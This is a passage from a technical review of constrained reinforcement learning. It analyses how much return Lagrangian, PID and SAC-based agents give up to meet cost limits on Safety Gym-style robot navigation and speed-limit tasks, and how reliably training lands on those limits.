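On the two easier tasks, TRPO-Lagrangian clearly beats choosing at random between driving recklessly and staying still, but PPO-Lagrangian barely does. On CarGoal2, both Lagrangian versions have lower returns than random choice. The results are noisy (TRPO-Lagrangian's cost of 40 on CarGoal2 has a spread of ±20), so the fairest conclusion is that neither does better than random choice on this task. The 5% and 11% are therefore very weak evidence of how much return a robot must give up to meet the task's cost limit.

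### PointGoal1 in different implementations

The PPO and TRPO versions of PID control differ even more. On PointGoal1, OmniSafe reports a return of 8.4 at a cost of 25.7 for PID control with PPO, and 19.2 at a cost of 21.4 with TRPO. Both versions update the multiplier by the same kind of rule, and PPO and TRPO get nearly the same return without a limit, so much of the gap must come from how the policy learns under a penalty. TRPO with PID control also has the highest return of any algorithm in the table that meets the limit on this task. It keeps 71% of unconstrained TRPO's return, so meeting the limit requires giving up at most 29% of that return.

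Different implementations of the same algorithm also give different results. Ji and colleagues compared their own library, SafePO, with two older ones, including the code OpenAI released with Safety Gym. With TRPO-Lagrangian on PointGoal1, SafePO reached 72% of PPO's return, OpenAI's code reached 65% and the third library reached 33%. All three met the limit. Someone who had only the third library would conclude that the limit reduces the return by two-thirds, when at least 39 percentage points of that loss came from the implementation or its settings.

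Newer code is not always better. OpenAI's PPO-Lagrangian kept 66% of PPO's return at a cost of about 19, while SafePO's version kept 47% at a cost of about 38. The standard Lagrangian methods seem to have made little progress on this task since 2019.

### A stronger learner at the same limit

Moghimi and Ávila Pires got much better results on the Car tasks with an agent based on Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an algorithm that learns from stored experience as well as new episodes. The agent's critics predict the whole distribution of future reward and cost instead of only the averages. The full agent, called UCP, also observes how much of its cost budget remains, and its penalty applies only to cost above the budget in each episode.

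They also tested a simpler version without the last two features, an ordinary Lagrangian method that limits average cost and adjusts λ by the gradient update. On CarGoal1 with a cost limit of 25, it averaged a return of 36.7 and a cost of 19.2 over five runs. The best earlier returns they knew of that met the limit were 29.1, from a method that learns a model of the environment, and 22.1, from a version of TRPO that ends the episode when the agent exceeds its limit.

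A return of 36.7 is about the same as the 36.6 of unconstrained TRPO, which had a cost of 55.6. A policy can therefore meet the limit and still match TRPO's return, so the task did not force the 9.6 drop in return seen with TRPO-Lagrangian.

The SAC-based agent might earn a return higher than 36.7 without the limit, and only an unconstrained run of the same agent would show how much higher. Comparing its constrained return with TRPO's unconstrained return gives a useful bound on the frontier, but does not measure how much the limit reduces the agent's return.

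Another version of UCP, which observes its remaining budget but was trained with only one starting budget, had a return of 30.1 at an average cost of 2.9. TRPO-Lagrangian had a lower return, 27.0, at about nine times the cost. Full UCP had a return of 33.3 at a cost of 11.0, and its cost exceeded 25 in 9% of episodes, compared with 29% for the simpler Lagrangian version. On this task, a designer can make high-cost episodes much rarer by giving up about a tenth of the return.

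Moghimi and Ávila Pires report large improvements over the older algorithms on all 16 navigation tasks they tried, even after retuning those algorithms, which helped in several cases. On the six velocity tasks, UCP matched or slightly beat the best older algorithm. This contrast supports the earlier reading of the velocity results, that most of the lost return comes from obeying the speed limit, so a better algorithm can recover little of it. In the navigation tasks, the older algorithms could have earned more return while still obeying the constraint.

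It is less clear how much of the loss is avoidable on a crowded course. On CarGoal2, UCP had a return of 12.5 at a cost of 17.2, more than three times TRPO-Lagrangian's return at less than half its cost. A version with a separate multiplier for each kind of cost did better, with a return of 14.2 at a cost of 12.5. Under looser budgets, the same agent had a return of 16.4 at a cost of 27.9, slightly over the limit. Randomly choosing the looser-budget policy in 81% of episodes and the stricter one in the rest would give a return of about 16 at an average cost of 25.

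That is half of unconstrained TRPO's return of 32.2, whereas TRPO-Lagrangian kept only 11% and did not meet the limit. Some of the lost return is probably unavoidable, because dense hazards force the robot to take longer routes to each goal. But the older results on CarGoal1 also suggested that the limit required a large loss of return, until a stronger learner met it. Half of TRPO's return is therefore best read as an upper bound on the loss that the limit requires.

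## How steeply return falls as the limit tightens

To see how steeply return falls as the limit tightens, an experimenter has to train many agents to reach different levels of cost and plot their returns against cost. Results at a single limit cannot show whether a slightly tighter one would reduce return a little or eliminate nearly all of it.

### Two kinds of sweep

In a multiplier sweep, the experimenter trains separate agents at different fixed values of λ. In the October 2025 version of their study, Spoor and colleagues used 25 values for each of four navigation tasks, with ten seeds per value. They averaged return and cost over the last 5% of training to get one point on the curve per value. An agent trained at λ = 0 is ordinary PPO, and its point lies at the high-cost end. As λ grows, the points should move towards lower cost and lower return.

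To find the return at a cost limit of 25, they plotted return and cost against λ and looked for the λ at which the cost curve crossed 25. This value rose from Circle, where the robot earns reward for circling inside a boundary, to Goal and then to Button, but was lower for Push than for Button, even though they consider Push the most complex of the four tasks. They searched up to λ = 2 for Circle and up to λ = 8 for Button, so a range that suits one task can miss the right value on another.

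In a limit sweep, the experimenter chooses a series of cost limits and lets the algorithm adjust λ. Spoor and colleagues did this too, training PPO-Lagrangian at limits of 10, 25, 50, 100, 150 and 200.

In a multiplier sweep, the experimenter cannot choose where the points will fall, especially along a straight part of the frontier. A limit sweep lets the experimenter target any cost, but the result also depends on how well the algorithm adjusts λ. If training misses the limit, the point belongs at the agent's actual cost rather than at the limit.

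Averaging over seeds is valid in both cases. Picking one of ten trained policies at random before each episode yields, on average, the mean return and cost of the ten. The true frontier therefore lies on or above the averaged point, apart from measurement noise.

### Curves drawn across algorithms

Some papers use the term "Pareto frontier" differently. SafeOR-Gym, a 2025 benchmark of operations research problems by Asha Ramanujam and colleagues, draws its frontier through the algorithms that no other algorithm beats on both return and cost. This frontier can help someone choose an algorithm, but its slope doesn't show how much return would fall under a tighter limit.

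For example, in Belouadah and colleagues' results on PointGoal with a cost limit of 25, PPO-Lagrangian finished with a return of 21.8 at a cost of 22.0, and their own method, CSPO, finished with a return of 23.8 at a cost of 23.7. A line through the two points has a slope of about 1.2 units of return per unit of cost. But both algorithms had the same limit, and the difference of 1.7 between their costs is mostly an accident of training, so we can't infer from these results that CSPO's return would fall to 21.8 if its limit were lowered to 22.

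### Three shapes

In the March 2026 version of their study, Spoor and colleagues extended the multiplier sweep to eight tasks, including the four navigation tasks and speed-limit tasks for simulated running robots. They again used 25 fixed multipliers and ten seeds, but trained each agent for 35 million steps. This sweep accounts for 2,000 of the study's 2,480 runs and took 70 billion simulated steps, more than most developers could run for their own task.

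The curves have three different shapes:

- On Circle, return rises steeply with cost up to about 20 and is flat above that.
- On Button, the curve is nearly straight, so each extra unit of permitted cost adds about the same return.
- On Hopper, the one-legged running robot, the curve is steep at low cost, then flat, then steep again.

On Circle, return rises steeply with the first units of cost and then almost levels off, as expected from theory. Tightening the limit from 100 to 25 loses very little return, but below 20, each further unit of tightening lowers it sharply. The usual limit of 25 lies just above the bend, so it hardly restricts the agent.

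There is no such bend on Button, so there is no natural place to put the limit. The designer has to decide how much return a unit of cost is worth, even though a cost limit was meant to make that judgement unnecessary.

Hopper's curve is not concave, so unless the dent is noise, a higher return than the sweep found must be achievable over the flat stretch. This is an inference from the theory, not a finding by Spoor and colleagues.

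If the upper part of the curve is accurate, a designer who tightens the limit across the flat stretch lowers the best return she can get, even though the curve shows no loss there. A concave frontier never gets steeper as cost rises, so the true frontier must be at least as steep over the flat stretch as it is above it. The measured curve looks flat because the sweep's policies in the middle are worse than they could be.

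### Why λ does not give the slope

In the March version, λ does not give the slope of the frontier, because Spoor and colleagues rescale the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient. The two gradients then cancel at λ = 1 on any smooth, sloping part of the frontier, whether the slope is 0.1 or 2.

With exact gradients, the sweep would hardly work, because at any other λ training would settle only at the ends, at corners or on flat parts. Sampling noise probably makes the sweep work. A gradient estimated from a batch of episodes contains a large random error, and if the errors make up most of both gradients' lengths, the ratio between the lengths stays fairly steady. λ then works like an ordinary penalty weight in unknown units.

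The slope therefore has to be calculated from the points, as the difference in return divided by the difference in cost. The rescaling also makes the dent in Hopper's curve less surprising, because the penalised objective changed during each run.

### The loss between two limits

Spoor and colleagues also trained agents with the gradient update of λ at two limits per task. The table gives the agents' returns on three navigation tasks. The last two columns are calculated from these returns, assuming that each agent's cost was close to its limit.

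| Task | Return at limit 25 | Return at limit 10 | Return lost | Return lost per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 22.8 | 6.6 | 71% | 1.08 |
| Button | 5.6 | 0.5 | 91% | 0.34 |
| Push | 4.4 | 0.6 | 86% | 0.25 |

Percentages are a better way to compare tasks than the raw slopes in the last column, because rescaling the reward or the cost does not change them. Multiplying Button's rewards by ten, for example, would raise its slope to 3.4 without changing the task. Goal has by far the steepest slope, yet it keeps the largest share of its return.

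Percentage drops in return also have a weakness, because they depend on where the reward scale sets zero. In the standard versions of Hopper and Walker2d, the robot earns one unit of reward for every step it stays upright, or up to 1,000 per episode. Suppose the robot stays upright for a full episode and earns 3,000 in total, and a tighter limit lowers that by 240. The drop is 8% of its total return but 12% of the 2,000 it earns by moving forward.

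On Circle, return did not fall when the limit tightened from 25 to 10. This is odd because, in the multiplier sweep, return fell steeply as cost dropped below 20. Either the gradient update produced better low-cost policies than the fixed multipliers did, or the agents with a limit of 10 finished with costs above it.

For the running robots, the two limits were 400 and 25, a much larger change. Walker2d lost about 8% of its return, and Hopper lost none.

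### A loss too steep to be the task's own

On Goal, Button and Push, the designer could have reached an average cost of 10 without training a new policy, by running the limit-25 policy in 40% of episodes and leaving the robot still in the rest. If nothing runs into the stationary robot, the average cost would be 0.4 × 25 = 10, and the average return would be 40% of that policy's return.

That comes to 9.1 on Goal, 2.2 on Button and 1.8 on Push. The agents that PPO-Lagrangian trained for a limit of 10 earned 6.6, 0.5 and 0.6, so training for the tighter limit gave a worse result on all three tasks than sometimes switching the robot off.

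By the same argument, if standing still incurs no cost and earns no return, tightening the cost limit by any percentage lowers the best achievable return by at most that percentage. Going from 25 to 10 cuts the limit by 60%, so the true frontier falls by at most 60%. The measured losses of 71%, 91% and 86% are all larger, so at least part of each must come from training rather than from the task itself.

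The true loss of return on Goal is probably far below 60%. With the Car robot, Moghimi and Ávila Pires's agent that observed its remaining budget incurred 85% less cost than their simpler Lagrangian agent and earned only 18% less return. Car moves differently from Point, and the two agents used different methods, so this comparison doesn't measure the slope cleanly. But it shows that a robot can collect most of the available reward while hardly touching a hazard.

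PPO-Lagrangian does much better at a limit of 25. On PointGoal1, Spoor and colleagues report a return of 22.8, only 10% below that of OmniSafe's unconstrained PPO, at less than half the cost. This is twice the return that mixing the unconstrained policy with a stationary robot would give. Spoor and colleagues trained their agents for longer, so the limit may reduce return by more than 10%. On this task, the method evidently works at a limit of 25 and starts to fail somewhere between 25 and 10.

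A likely reason is that a heavy penalty discourages movement before the robot has learned to avoid hazards, which also seemed to hold back Doggo in the 2019 baselines.

### A ratio for comparing trade-offs

The evaluation of a method called SafeQIL measures such a trade-off by dividing the percentage fall in cost by the percentage fall in return. A ratio of 5 means that cost falls by 5% for each 1% fall in return. The table gives this ratio for Spoor and colleagues' results, using the change in the limit in place of the change in cost.

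| Task and method | Change of limit | Reduction in limit | Return lost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, gradient update | 25 to 10 | 60% | 71% | 0.84 |
| Push, gradient update | 25 to 10 | 60% | 86% | 0.69 |
| Button, gradient update | 25 to 10 | 60% | 91% | 0.66 |
| Walker2d, gradient update | 400 to 25 | 94% | about 8% | about 12 |
| Walker2d and Hopper, fixed multiplier | 400 to 25 | 94% | 35–38% | 2.5–2.7 |

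On a task where standing still incurs no cost, a designer can get a ratio of 1 by switching the robot off in some episodes, so a ratio below 1 means that constrained training was not worth doing. This comparison makes the ratio easier to interpret than a raw slope.

However, the ratio is undefined when return does not fall, as with Hopper under the gradient update, and a little noise changes it enormously when return falls by only 1% or 2%. It is 1 everywhere on a straight frontier through zero, but on a straight frontier that has a positive return at zero cost, it rises as the starting cost falls, even though the slope is constant. It also treats a cut from 400 to 200 as equal to a cut from 20 to 10, though the two may prevent different amounts of harm.

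### Where the two sweeps disagree

The last two rows of the table describe the same change of limit. Spoor and colleagues found that return fell by about 8% on Walker2d and not at all on Hopper when they used the gradient update, but by 35–38% on both robots when they used the best fixed multiplier for each limit. The method of tracing the curve affects the fall in return here more than anything else in the table.

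Their earlier version contains a probable explanation. On Button and Push, the gradient update at a limit of 25 reached higher returns than the fixed multiplier whose cost matched that limit, and the training curves showed that the two methods learn in a different order. With a fixed multiplier, the full penalty applies from the first step, and the agent's return rises slowly. With the gradient update, λ starts near zero, so the agent first learns the task at a high cost and then adjusts its behaviour as the penalty grows. A robot that is penalised from the start may never learn to run well, but one that has already learned to run can presumably learn to run more slowly.

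If so, a multiplier sweep exaggerates how steeply return falls. Agents with a large λ do not learn the task properly, so the return at the low-cost end of the curve is too low. Agents with a small λ learn it properly but cause more harm during training.

The small losses under the gradient update may be misleading in the other direction, because a loss is also small if the agent does badly at the loose limit. OmniSafe's results for the four-legged Ant give an idea of the return to expect at a limit of 400. Running the unconstrained PPO policy in 41% of episodes and the PPO-Lagrangian policy in the rest would give an average cost of 400 and a return of about 4,370. PPO-Lagrangian alone has a cost of 12 and a return 25% lower than that.

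Walker2d and Hopper may differ from Ant. But if agents in these tasks also earn much more when they ignore the speed limit, the true frontier can't be almost flat between 25 and 400, and the agents with a limit of 400 must have fallen short of it. This could happen, for example, if λ rises while the robot is over the limit and pushes it into a slow, safe gait that it never leaves. Checking whether the agents fell short would require comparing the return at each limit with random mixtures like the one for Ant.

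### The straighter curves of 2025

In the October 2025 version, Spoor and colleagues instead found that return was almost linear in cost on all four navigation tasks, and they wrote that none of the plots showed a clear Pareto frontier. They could not tell whether this came from the way the tasks define reward and cost.

A straight line is a valid Pareto frontier, since each point on it has either a higher return or a lower cost than any other. But the plots had no bend. A bend makes a limit attractive because it lets a designer remove a lot of cost while giving up little return.

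The 2025 version trained its sweep agents for 10 million steps instead of the later version's 35 million, used smaller networks with two layers of 64 units, and did not rescale gradients. In some runs, return on Push had not settled by the end of training. The later version changed all three settings at once, so we can't tell which change produced the bend on Circle. But the tasks stayed the same, so the earlier Circle curve must have been straight because of how the agents were trained.

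Returns rose as well. In a separate set of longer runs in 2025, the gradient update's best return while its cost was under 25 was 18.8 on Goal, 5.2 on Button and 3.0 on Push. In 2026, the returns at the same limit were 22.8, 5.6 and 4.4, which is about 20% higher on Goal and 45% higher on Push, even compared with the best point of the earlier runs. These gains are not evidence about the hazards, which had not moved.

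Training can produce a straight line if the agent responds to a higher penalty only by doing less of everything. Return and cost then shrink in the same proportion, and the points fall on a line through the origin. A better agent finds routes around the hazards, which lowers cost with less loss of return, so the curve bends upwards away from that line. Button's curve was still nearly straight in 2026, so either its buttons and moving obstacles make each unit of cost reduction lower return by the same amount, or PPO had not yet learned to work around them.

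Nearly all of this evidence comes from PPO. The 2026 version includes a curve for SAC, but it is preliminary, so it is unclear whether the three shapes would also appear with other algorithms.

### Three limits on eight tasks

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that runs both simulation and training on a graphics processor, which makes sweeps much faster. It simulated 25 to 180 times as many steps per second as Safety-Gymnasium on the three tasks its developers compared. Its eight tasks include versions of Goal, Circle and Push, and new ones such as moving a humanoid forward under a low ceiling.

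Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian on these tasks at limits of 15, 25 and 35. Return fell on every task as the limit tightened, and the drop from 25 to 15 was substantially larger than the drop from 35 to 25. They give the results as a chart, so the direction of the change is clearer than its size.

A concave frontier predicts this asymmetry, but PPO-Lagrangian would also produce it by training badly at tight limits, as it did on Goal, Button and Push. With only three limits, the two explanations are hard to separate. A comparison with choosing randomly between standing still and the policy trained at limit 25 would help. On tasks where standing still incurs no cost, a return at limit 15 below three-fifths of the return at 25 would point to poor training.

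On some tasks the asymmetry may be almost automatic. At the lowest difficulty level, unconstrained PPO stays within a limit of 25 on two of the eight tasks, one with a low ceiling and one where a walking robot has to step around hazards on a path. If the sweep used that level, raising the limit to 35 could not have helped PPO-Lagrangian on those two tasks, but lowering it to 15 could still have restricted it.

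One of their episodes illustrates a gentle slope. On Point Goal, an unconstrained PPO agent drove straight through the hazards and reached 33 goals. An agent trained with CRPO went around most of them and reached 31, so the detours reduced the number of goals by only 6% in this single episode.

Tomilin and colleagues also varied each algorithm's settings, and the effects give a scale for judging the slopes. Lowering PPO's limit on changes to the action probabilities from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the reward of PPO-Lagrangian, PID control and P3O on Point Push from between 25 and 34 to about 81. The return more than doubled even though this setting is unrelated to cost or its limit. Someone who traced a frontier at 0.3 would have drawn the whole curve far too low and could not have detected the error from its shape.

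Changing the algorithm can matter as much. At a limit of 25, the Lagrangian version of SAC reached a return of 4,988 on the low-ceiling task, compared with 2,719 for PPO-Lagrangian. PPO-Lagrangian had higher returns on Point Goal and Ant's speed-limit task, but SAC's final costs on those tasks were only 5.4 and 0.4. Comparing these returns by limit alone would mix the effect of the algorithm with the effect of a much lower cost. Plotting each result at its actual cost avoids this.

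Detecting a small slope also takes many runs. With ten seeds, the 95% confidence interval in CRAX extended about 5% either side of the mean on the easiest tasks and about 30% on the hardest. If returns on Walker2d vary as much as on the harder tasks, an 8% drop in return between two limits could be due to chance.

Belouadah and colleagues trained CSPO on PointGoal under a range of cost limits. They report that training stayed stable as the limit tightened and that the return adapted to the permitted cost, but they present this as training curves. The curves are better evidence that the method can follow different limits than of how much return is lost at each one.

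### When return is not the task

A frontier is only as meaningful as the return it plots. *Seeing Before Colliding* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) trains a simulated racing car in Safety-Gymnasium's FormulaOne task, where the car incurs a cost for each step in contact with a barrier. The task's own reward is so sparse that PPO learns almost nothing from it. Tetteh and Fleming therefore add a bonus from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a written description. At each step, the car earns more if its camera image resembles descriptions of good driving.

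On the hardest track, with a cost limit of 25, PPO-Lagrangian with this bonus had a return of 63.8 at a cost of 40.7. The full method also gives less weight to the bonus when CLIP's scores are ambiguous, and uses CLIP's estimate of danger to raise λ early. It had a return of 31.8 at a cost of 22.5. Cost fell by 45% and return by 50%, a ratio of 0.9, which looks like a steep frontier.

But most of that return seems to be the bonus. The bonus is 0.1 times a score between 0 and 1, and CLIP's typical similarity between an image and a fitting description would put the score at a little over 0.6. Over 1,000 steps, that adds up to between 60 and 65, whether or not the car gets anywhere. When Tetteh and Fleming tested the full method on held-out seeds, its average return was 0.07, against 0.10 for plain PPO-Lagrangian. The fall from 63.8 to 31.8 may be mainly because the full method shrinks the bonus,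 which is the reason Tetteh and Fleming give, so it is weak evidence of how much progress a car has to give up to drive more safely.

They also trained the version with the plain bonus at limits of 15 and 35. At a limit of 25, the agent finished almost 16 units over, so the returns from this sweep must be plotted at the costs the agent actually reached. Two limits 20 units apart may not produce costs 20 units apart.

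The constrained agents without a bonus show how a measured frontier can flatten at the bottom. In a clean version of the environment, PPO-Lagrangian, CPO and PID control all had average costs between 20.9 and 23.0, within the limit, and returns of 0.1 or 0.2. They met the limit by ceasing to make progress along the track. Tightening the limit further would hardly change their return, so the curve would look flat, which is desirable only when the return is high enough to be useful.

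### Choosing a limit from the curve

Spoor and colleagues recommend replacing the customary cost limits for their tasks. A limit is useful in a benchmark if return depends on cost at that limit. On Circle, a limit of 25 lies on the flat part of the curve, so an algorithm that controls cost poorly can still earn nearly the full return. A limit below 20 would separate good methods from bad ones. On Goal, Button and Push, a limit of 10 is restrictive enough that PPO-Lagrangian loses to a robot that stands still most of the time, so new methods have plenty of room to improve.

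By contrast, a designer who wants to deploy a robot would like a limit just above the bend, where the robot keeps most of its return and finishing a few units below the limit reduces that return only slightly. If her requirement allows a cost of 25 and the curve is flat down to 20, she can set the limit at 20 and gain a safety margin with almost no loss of return. If the curve is steep at 25, she might lose a large part of the return with the same margin, so she has more reason to look for a better training method before accepting the loss.

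To use the curve in this way, she should first replace any dent with the straight line above it, which she can achieve by choosing at random between the policies at the line's two ends. On tasks where standing still incurs no cost, the line can start from zero return at zero cost. On Goal, this correction raises the return at a cost of 10 from 6.6 to 9.1 and reduces the loss from tightening the limit from 71% to 60%. The corrected curve still understates what a better-trained robot could do, but reaching it requires no further training, provided that the requirement applies to the average cost and the robot is allowed to stand still in some episodes.

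## How reliably training lands on its limit

A designer can use a measured frontier to estimate the return at a cost of 25, but an agent trained with a cost limit of 25 may finish at a cost of 5 or 30. Its cost may also cross the limit many times during training, and settings that worked on one task may fail on another.

### Final costs and their limits

In the 2026 version of their study, Spoor and colleagues trained ten agents for each combination of task, limit and method of setting λ. On Goal with a limit of 10, the agents with the PID update finished at an average cost of 27.5, nearly three times the limit. On Circle with a limit of 25, the agents with a fixed multiplier finished at 4.8, about a fifth of the limit. On Goal with a limit of 25, all three methods exceeded the limit.

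The next table gives the average final costs of the running robots.

| Robot | Limit | Fixed λ | Gradient update | PID update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 25 | 6.3 | 24.5 | 26.6 |
| Walker2d | 25 | 3.0 | 22.6 | 29.8 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 4.8 | 22.3 | 16.8 |
| Ant | 25 | 0.5 | 27.8 | 18.6 |
| Hopper | 400 | 429 | 358 | 347 |
| Walker2d | 400 | 410 | 382 | 418 |
| HalfCheetah | 400 | 284 | 315 | 387 |
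| Ant | 400 | 506 | 323 | 377 |

The gradient update met the limit in seven of the eight cases. It finished within about 11% of the limit when the limit was 25, and 5% to 21% below it when the limit was 400. The PID update exceeded the limit in three cases, but it finished closer to the limit of 400 than the gradient update did on three of the four robots.

The fixed multipliers did badly at a cost limit of 25, where every robot's final cost was below 7. Spoor and colleagues had read each multiplier off the smoothed cost curve from their sweep, then trained ten new agents with it. Smoothing may explain the low costs. Where a curve drops steeply and then levels out near zero, smoothing raises the bottom of the drop, so the smoothed curve crosses 25 at too large a multiplier. On Ant, the agents with this multiplier averaged a return of −2,602, compared with 3,387 for the gradient update, so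 some of them must have failed at the task altogether.

Some of the 35–38% fall in return with fixed multipliers on Walker2d and Hopper also came from missing the limit, because the agents cut cost from just over 400 to 3 and 6 when the limit allowed 25.

The PID update probably missed the limit on Goal because its gains were too small. Spoor and colleagues set K_P and K_I to 0.0001 and K_D to zero. With the cost 17.5 over the limit, the integral term raises λ by 0.00175 per update, so λ needs about 570 updates to rise by 1. If each batch held 20,000 steps, as in the 2025 version, that takes about 11 million steps, or a third of the run. The integral term keeps growing while the cost is over the limit, so training had not settled when it stopped.

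The proportional term added only another 0.00175 to λ, whereas FSRL's default gain would have added 0.875. With gains this small, the PID update is in effect a very slow gradient update, so its results are weak evidence of what proportional control can do. Spoor and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one configuration, which they describe as the most common in practice.

### Violations during training

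An agent's cost can end at the limit after swinging above and below it for most of the run, because λ lags behind the cost. In the 2025 version of their paper, Spoor and colleagues measured how often the cost exceeded the limit after first coming down to it. On Circle, it did so in 44.7% of steps with the gradient update and 17.3% with PID. PID had no advantage on Button, where the figures were 24.4% with the gradient update and 26.6% with PID.

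A violation rate of 44.7% is close to what a method that lands exactly on its limit would produce, because a cost that varies evenly around the limit is over it half the time, however small the variation. The rate also doesn't measure the size of the violations. Suppose the limit is 25 and one agent's cost alternates between 24 and 26. Its violation rate is 50%, and its excess averages 0.5, counting time under the limit as zero. Another agent has a cost of 10 for 80% of the time and 85 for the rest. Its cost also averages 25 and its violation rate is only 20%, but its excess averages 12.

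Counting from the first time the cost reaches the limit also leaves out early training, when the agent is usually furthest over the limit. This favours a slow multiplier, because it takes longer to bring the cost down and more of its training goes uncounted. The 2025 version used the same small PID gains. Even a cost 100 over the limit would have added only 0.01 to λ through the proportional term, so the lower rate on Circle is more likely to come from a slower integral term than from proportional control.

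How much this matters depends on where the agent trains. In a simulator, violations harm nobody, and the developer can save policies throughout the run and keep the best one. Spoor and colleagues suggest judging Lagrangian methods partly by their best saved policy, since these methods approach the limit over time rather than enforce it at every step. But when a robot learns in a real warehouse, violations during training do actual harm.

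### A tuned multiplier does not carry over

If one value of λ worked for many tasks, a designer could find it once and skip the automatic update. The table lists the best fixed multipliers that Spoor and colleagues read from their 2026 curves.

| Task | Looser limit | Best λ | Tighter limit | Best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 25 | 0.80 | 10 | 1.07 |
| Goal | 25 | 2.31 | 10 | 4.67 |
| Button | 25 | 4.33 | 10 | 7.95 |
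| Push | 25 | 0.73 | 10 | 2.24 |
| Hopper | 400 | 0.07 | 25 | 1.11 |
| Walker2d | 400 | 0.53 | 25 | 1.19 |
| HalfCheetah | 400 | 0.79 | 25 | 1.70 |
| Ant | 400 | 0.61 | 25 | 1.28 |

At a limit of 25, the best value on the navigation tasks ranges from 0.73 on Push to 4.33 on Button, a factor of six, even though both tasks use the same Point robot. Spoor and colleagues rescaled the gradients, so differences in reward units cannot explain the range.

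There is also no simple rule for adjusting λ when the limit changes. Tightening the limit from 25 to 10 raised the best λ by a third on Circle, doubled it on Goal and tripled it on Push.

The running robots' best multipliers at a limit of 25 are probably all too large, because they produced costs between 0.5 and 6.3, well below the limit. Their narrow range, from 1.1 to 1.7, is therefore less encouraging than it looks. Hopper's value of 0.07 is also doubtful, because the sweep's multipliers started at 0.1.

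With a fixed multiplier, cost varies widely between agents trained on the same task with the same limit. On Walker2d with a limit of 400, the fixed multiplier's average cost was 410 with a spread of ±319, compared with ±59 for the gradient update and ±25 for PID. On Hopper, the spreads were ±199 for the fixed multiplier, ±35 for the gradient update and ±45 for PID. An automatic update raises λ when an agent's cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below, while a fixed multiplier makes no such correction. This correction seems a better argument for automatic updates than the time they save on tuning.

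### Learning rates and starting values

Updating λ automatically by gradient still requires choosing a learning rate and a starting value for λ, and a setting that is right for one algorithm can be far off for another.

In *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) varied the learning rate of λ in two methods built on TD3, an algorithm that reuses stored experience. They tested an ordinary Lagrangian method on a speed-limit task for a simulated car. On simulated driving, they tested Feasible Actor-Critic (FAC), which trains a second neural network to output a separate λ for each state. In both methods, oscillations in λ made the learning curves oscillate too, and a higher learning rate could make performance much worse. These problems were worse with FAC. They present the results as curves, so the size of the effect is hard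 to judge.

They recommend a learning rate for λ far below the policy's, and they used 0.00001 for λ and 0.0003 for the policy. PPO-Lagrangian seems to contradict this advice. In the 2025 version of their study, Spoor and colleagues used 0.035 for λ, more than 100 times the policy's rate of 0.0003.

The raw learning rates are not comparable, however, because the algorithms update λ at different intervals. PPO-Lagrangian changes λ once per batch of 20,000 steps. With those settings, the policy takes up to 12,500 gradient steps on each batch, so it has ample opportunity to respond before λ moves again. A method that updates λ far more often needs a much lower rate to give the policy the same opportunity. Carrying a setting over from one algorithm to another requires matching how far λ moves while the policy adapts, which depends on more than the learning rate.

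Zhang and colleagues also show that an ordinary Lagrangian method can miss a very tight limit by a wide margin. They limited discounted future cost to 0.1, with a discount factor of 0.99. An agent that is unsafe in a share p of its steps has a discounted cost of about 100p, so this limit allows roughly 0.1% of steps to be unsafe. On a speed-limit task for a four-legged robot, the Lagrangian agents finished with 27% of their steps unsafe. On the other five tasks, the share ranged from 0.03% to 6.3%, and only the agents that balanced a pole on a cart were within the limit. Each figure is an average of five runs.

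The starting value of λ can matter too. In *SHAPO*, Mani, Pequignot and colleagues (2026) trained agents with PID control of λ from several starting values, and the agents had different combinations of return and cost. For the navigation tasks, however, they measured cost as the total over all of training divided by the number of steps. A low starting λ makes the early episodes more dangerous, which raises this figure even if every run ends at the limit with the same policy. The experiment therefore shows clearly that the starting value affects harm during training, but it is weaker evidence of an effect on the final policy.

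Before each policy update, SHAPO finds a small change to the policy that would worsen the penalised return, calculates the gradient for the changed policy, and applies that gradient to the original one. Agents trained this way had a better combination of return and cost from every starting value that Mani and colleagues tried. However, they tuned SHAPO's two extra settings but not the older algorithm's settings, which gave SHAPO some advantage.

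### What FOCOPS is insensitive to

Zhang and colleagues describe their method, FOCOPS, as "generally insensitive" to the maximum value allowed for the cost multiplier. They report that removing this cap does not seem to reduce performance much.

A cap on the multiplier λ has no effect until λ reaches it. Suppose an agent needs λ = 1.5 to stay at its cost limit, and λ never rises above 1.9 during training. Caps of 2, 10 and infinity then produce the same run, while a cap of 1 would keep the penalty too low and leave the cost permanently over the limit. When reasonable caps all give similar results, it is mostly because λ rarely climbs very high, or because it does little lasting harm when it does. The cap then needs little care, but the settings that determine how λ reaches the right value may still need it.

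FOCOPS still needs a step size and a starting value for its multiplier. It also needs a value for T, which controls the size of each change, and Zhang and colleagues chose theirs by trying many. Depending on T, the same multiplier can produce a drastic correction or a mild one. In the earlier example of cutting across a hazard, the reward advantage is 2, the cost advantage is 3 and the multiplier λ is 1. Before rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1, FOCOPS multiplies the probability of this action by 0.14 at T = 0.5, by 0.51 at T = 1.5 and by 0.82 at T = 5.

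FOCOPS also landed less accurately on its limit in Belouadah and colleagues' goal tasks than in its original tests.

### The price of a safety margin

Spoor and colleagues ask whether designers should train with a stricter limit than the one they need. Their results on Button allow a rough estimate of how much return this would sacrifice. With a limit of 25, the agents trained with the PID update finished almost exactly at the limit on average, with a mean cost of 24.85, a spread of ±8.39 and a return of 5.41.

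Suppose that ±8.39 is the standard deviation across training runs and that the runs' costs follow a normal distribution. About 49% of runs would then exceed 25. For nine runs in ten to stay under the limit, the average has to be 1.28 standard deviations below it:

25 − 1.28 × 8.39 ≈ 14.3

With a limit of 10, the same method finished at a cost of 15.56 and a return of 3.83. On a straight line through the two results, return rises by 0.17 per unit of cost. Extending the line slightly below the lower point gives a return of about 3.6 at a cost of 14.3, a third less than 5.41. Keeping 84% of runs under the higher limit would require an average cost of 16.6 and lower the return by about a quarter.

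Lowering the limit from 25 to 10 reduced the actual cost by only 9.3. To get an average cost of 14.3, the designer would have to set the limit below 14.3, at about 8 if the same pattern holds. She would learn this only by training at several limits.

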